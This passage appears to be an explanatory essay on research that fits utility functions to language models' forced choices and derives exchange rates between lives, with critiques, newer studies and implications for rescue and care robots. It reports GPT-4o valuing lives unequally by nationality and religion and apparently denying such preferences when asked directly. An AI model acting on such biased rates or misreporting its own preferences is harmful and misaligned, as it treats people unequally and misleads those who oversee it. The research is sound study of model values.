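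These rates can differ widely between models. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested whether six models would accept inconveniences such as waiting or pain in return for between €0.10 and €1,000. For pain at half the level a person can tolerate, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5. GPT-4o began to accept at almost €150, and Mixtral accepted none of the offers. A care robot that used one of these models to decide whether to hurry a patient with a sore hip might treat the patient quite differently if its maker switched to another.

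### From forced choices to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole utility function that a model's choices imply. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. These four date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them.

Each question described two states of the world, and the model had to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and with the options in both orders, since models often favour one letter.

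The answers to a repeated question vary, so one fixed number per outcome cannot reproduce them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a logarithmic curve through the means:

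$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve for lives in Japan is $0.5\ln N+1.2$ and the curve for lives in the United States is $0.5\ln N+0.05$. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model will save one Japanese person rather than one American in about 87% of its answers, because $\Phi(1.15)\approx0.87$. The number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is the $N$ for which

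$$0.5\ln N+0.05=1.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=e^{2.3}\approx 10$$

and a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person would split the answers evenly.

The rate is the same for any number of lives only if both curves have the same slope. If the American slope were 0.4, one Japanese life would equal about 18 American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives would equal about 5,600, or 56 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate, and they leave out goods that the logarithmic curve fits badly.

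### Coherence, lotteries and countries

The larger models had consistent preferences. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) was below 1%. As models grew, a fitted utility function also more accurately predicted choices that had not been used to fit it. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

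These utilities need not obey the expected-utility rule, because they are fitted to how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, not derived from choices between gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern's are. To test the rule, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, to the list of outcomes and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, though the two values still did not match exactly. The gap also shrank with model size when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

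If the rule also held for rescues, a robot using the logarithmic curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one person or a hundred. The gamble saves about fifty people on average, so few designers would deliberately make a robot indifferent between the two.

The rates for lives attracted the most attention. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that it valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives. The same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly, they report.

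### News or a choice

A critic who reran the released code doubted that the models had understood the question as a choice about whom to save. Saving 600 people in one group did not rule out saving 500 in another, so a model might have been judging which outcome was better news. News that an American has recovered from malaria, for example, also implies that an American caught it, which is unusual and bad. The critic therefore reworded each option to state that the other group would die.

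| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Costs spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The three countries stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared. The new wording also changed choices between money and lives. In one trial with the original wording, the smaller GPT-4o mini chose 30 dollars over saving a person's life 68% of the time, but almost never did so when the options were swapped. When the wording spelled out what each choice would give up, it chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

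The study's lead author could not reproduce the choice of 30 dollars. In his trials, GPT-4o mini saved the life more than 95% of the time, and the fitted utilities were lower for nearly every sum of money than for the lives saved. When the critic tried again, the results ranged from choosing the money about 60% of the time to choosing the life about 90% of the time, so this example is weak evidence either way.

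The lead author had a better answer about the lives. He said that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that because people die of terminal illness everywhere, hearing of a case in a particular country adds little information. Adding that the patients "would otherwise die" had also made little difference to the results. But he agreed that the models do not have one utility function for all circumstances, and he said, without giving figures, that letting them reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one.

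Mazeika and colleagues had also tested their utilities by changing the language, spelling, phrasing and answer labels, and found high correlations between the results. This is compatible with the critic's result, because small changes in the utilities can produce large changes in the rates. In the worked example, raising the American curve by 0.35 halves the rate from ten to five. The utilities run from about −3 to 3 and cover hundreds of outcomes, so a shift of that size in a few of them would barely affect the correlation.

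The critic's wording is closer to the decision a rescue robot actually faces, since going to one person often means leaving another. The remark about reasoning is less reassuring for robots, because a robot has the least time to reason in an emergency, when it would most need rates close to one.

### A neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing a choice had produced the inequality. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries from the original analysis, three times in each direction. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint every time, so every country scored 0.50. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings instead of fitting curves, so their study does not give a corrected exchange rate.

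Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can reveal indifference. A model with no preference tends to give the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome comes first, so averaging over both orders produces an even split. They found that the fitted utilities predicted choices better with this averaging. Averaging addresses the worry about order, but it does not account for the neutral answers, because GPT-4o still favoured some countries in its forced answers after Khan and colleagues had averaged over both directions.

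GPT-4o may treat the lives as equal and break ties consistently, or its training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever a question compares nationalities. One test would be to ask it to choose between saving ten people in one country and eleven in another. If it still chose "No preference", the midpoint might reflect a gap in its ranking or a polite refusal, but it would not mean that each life counts the same.

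A robot that can reach only one of two sinking cars must choose whom to save. If its language model breaks ties by nationality, the robot will choose on that basis, even if the model would rate the two people equally in a survey with a neutral option. The designer can give the robot a neutral option too, by having it toss a coin whenever the model's output shows no preference.

### Tests on newer models

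Models newer than GPT-4o may still value lives at unequal rates. According to *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, the writer Arctotherium later used a similar method on newer models and found only one that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. The criticisms of the original wording also apply to this test.

Language models have been less consistent on moral questions than on economic ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for the small Qwen 3 (8B) to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models, though the models did worse on the requirement that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each answered 12 sets of moral vignettes. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and no model's answers fitted such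 a ranking in all 12 of its sets.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a cycle in gpt-oss-20b's choices on the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The language model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The random-utility model of Mazeika and colleagues cannot produce this cycle, because it predicts that the outcome with the higher mean utility will always be chosen more than half the time. The paper also counts milder inconsistencies, in which a language model chooses A over C less often than it chooses A over B or B over C. These are weaker evidence against the random-utility model, which allows them when outcomes differ in variance.

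*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which it is deployed. A test in a bare question-and-answer window may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a robot, where it also reads sensor reports, a map and the robot maker's instructions.

Even when a model's answers are stable, they may not affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to models' choices, then compares the work the models produced when a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome was at stake. In 8,400 blind comparisons, the work for the high-ranked outcome was not generally better. This counts against the idea that the models pursue high-ranked outcomes whenever they can. It is less reassuring for a robot that asks its model directly which of two people to save, because that question closely resembles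 the choices used to fit the utilities.

### Predicting how people would choose

Abdel Haq and colleagues, writing in April 2026, instead instructed GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, to choose as a person would, and compared its answers with those of people.

The researchers started with 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long. They varied the age at death between 60 and 90 and the income by up to a third in either direction, and added a sentence about hardship at work to some stories. Then 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, made 29,748 choices about which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

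Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time and disagreed 39% of the time, and we take the difference, 0.22, as their correlation. The correlation between the model and a person was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, or about 66% and 68% agreement. The model therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair. They estimate that the model picks that life 86% of the time when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points in each case.

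The choices also reveal exchange rates. Dividing the weight on an attribute by the weight on income shows how much income the chooser would give up for that attribute. The table sets the rate for people at 1.

| Who chooses | Longevity against income | Avoiding hardship against income |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 2.27 | 1.75 |

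Only the 2.27 figure differs from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of whole choices but moved its rates further from people's. So even if reasoning makes a model value lives in different countries more equally, it doesn't necessarily improve exchange rates in general.

The method recovers a typical American's preferences, but telling the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. A care robot that relied on it would therefore misjudge many patients with unusual preferences. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may be copying people's systematic biases along with their preferences.

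### Whether a robot should use these rates

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured describe how a model answers, and the method does not show that the answers are good. Mazeika and colleagues think many of them are bad and propose to replace them. In a trial, they trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen. Another Llama model played the citizens, six per question, using profiles drawn from US census data. The trial shows that developers can change a model's choices, but it gives the new choices no democratic authority, which would require real citizens who had heard the arguments and could be held to account for the result.

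Abdel Haq and colleagues come closer to what a designer could use, because they check the model against people. Their rates might supplement the evidence behind the value of a statistical life, or help a robot guess what a patient who cannot speak would want. But their participants chose between two possible lives for themselves, so a robot that used these rates to choose between patients would be applying trade-offs within one person's life to trade-offs between different people. Someone who would give up income to live five years longer has not said whether a robot should let a stranger die to give her those years.

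A designer can still use a language model to recognise a fallen person or plan a route, and leave the comparison of outcomes to a cost function that people can read and correct. If the model chooses the actions, the designer should test it in simulated rescues that use the robot's own software and instructions, changing only the victims' nationality or age, or the price of the property at risk. Neither approach is complete, because a written cost function relies on the model's description of who is in danger, and a simulation can cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.
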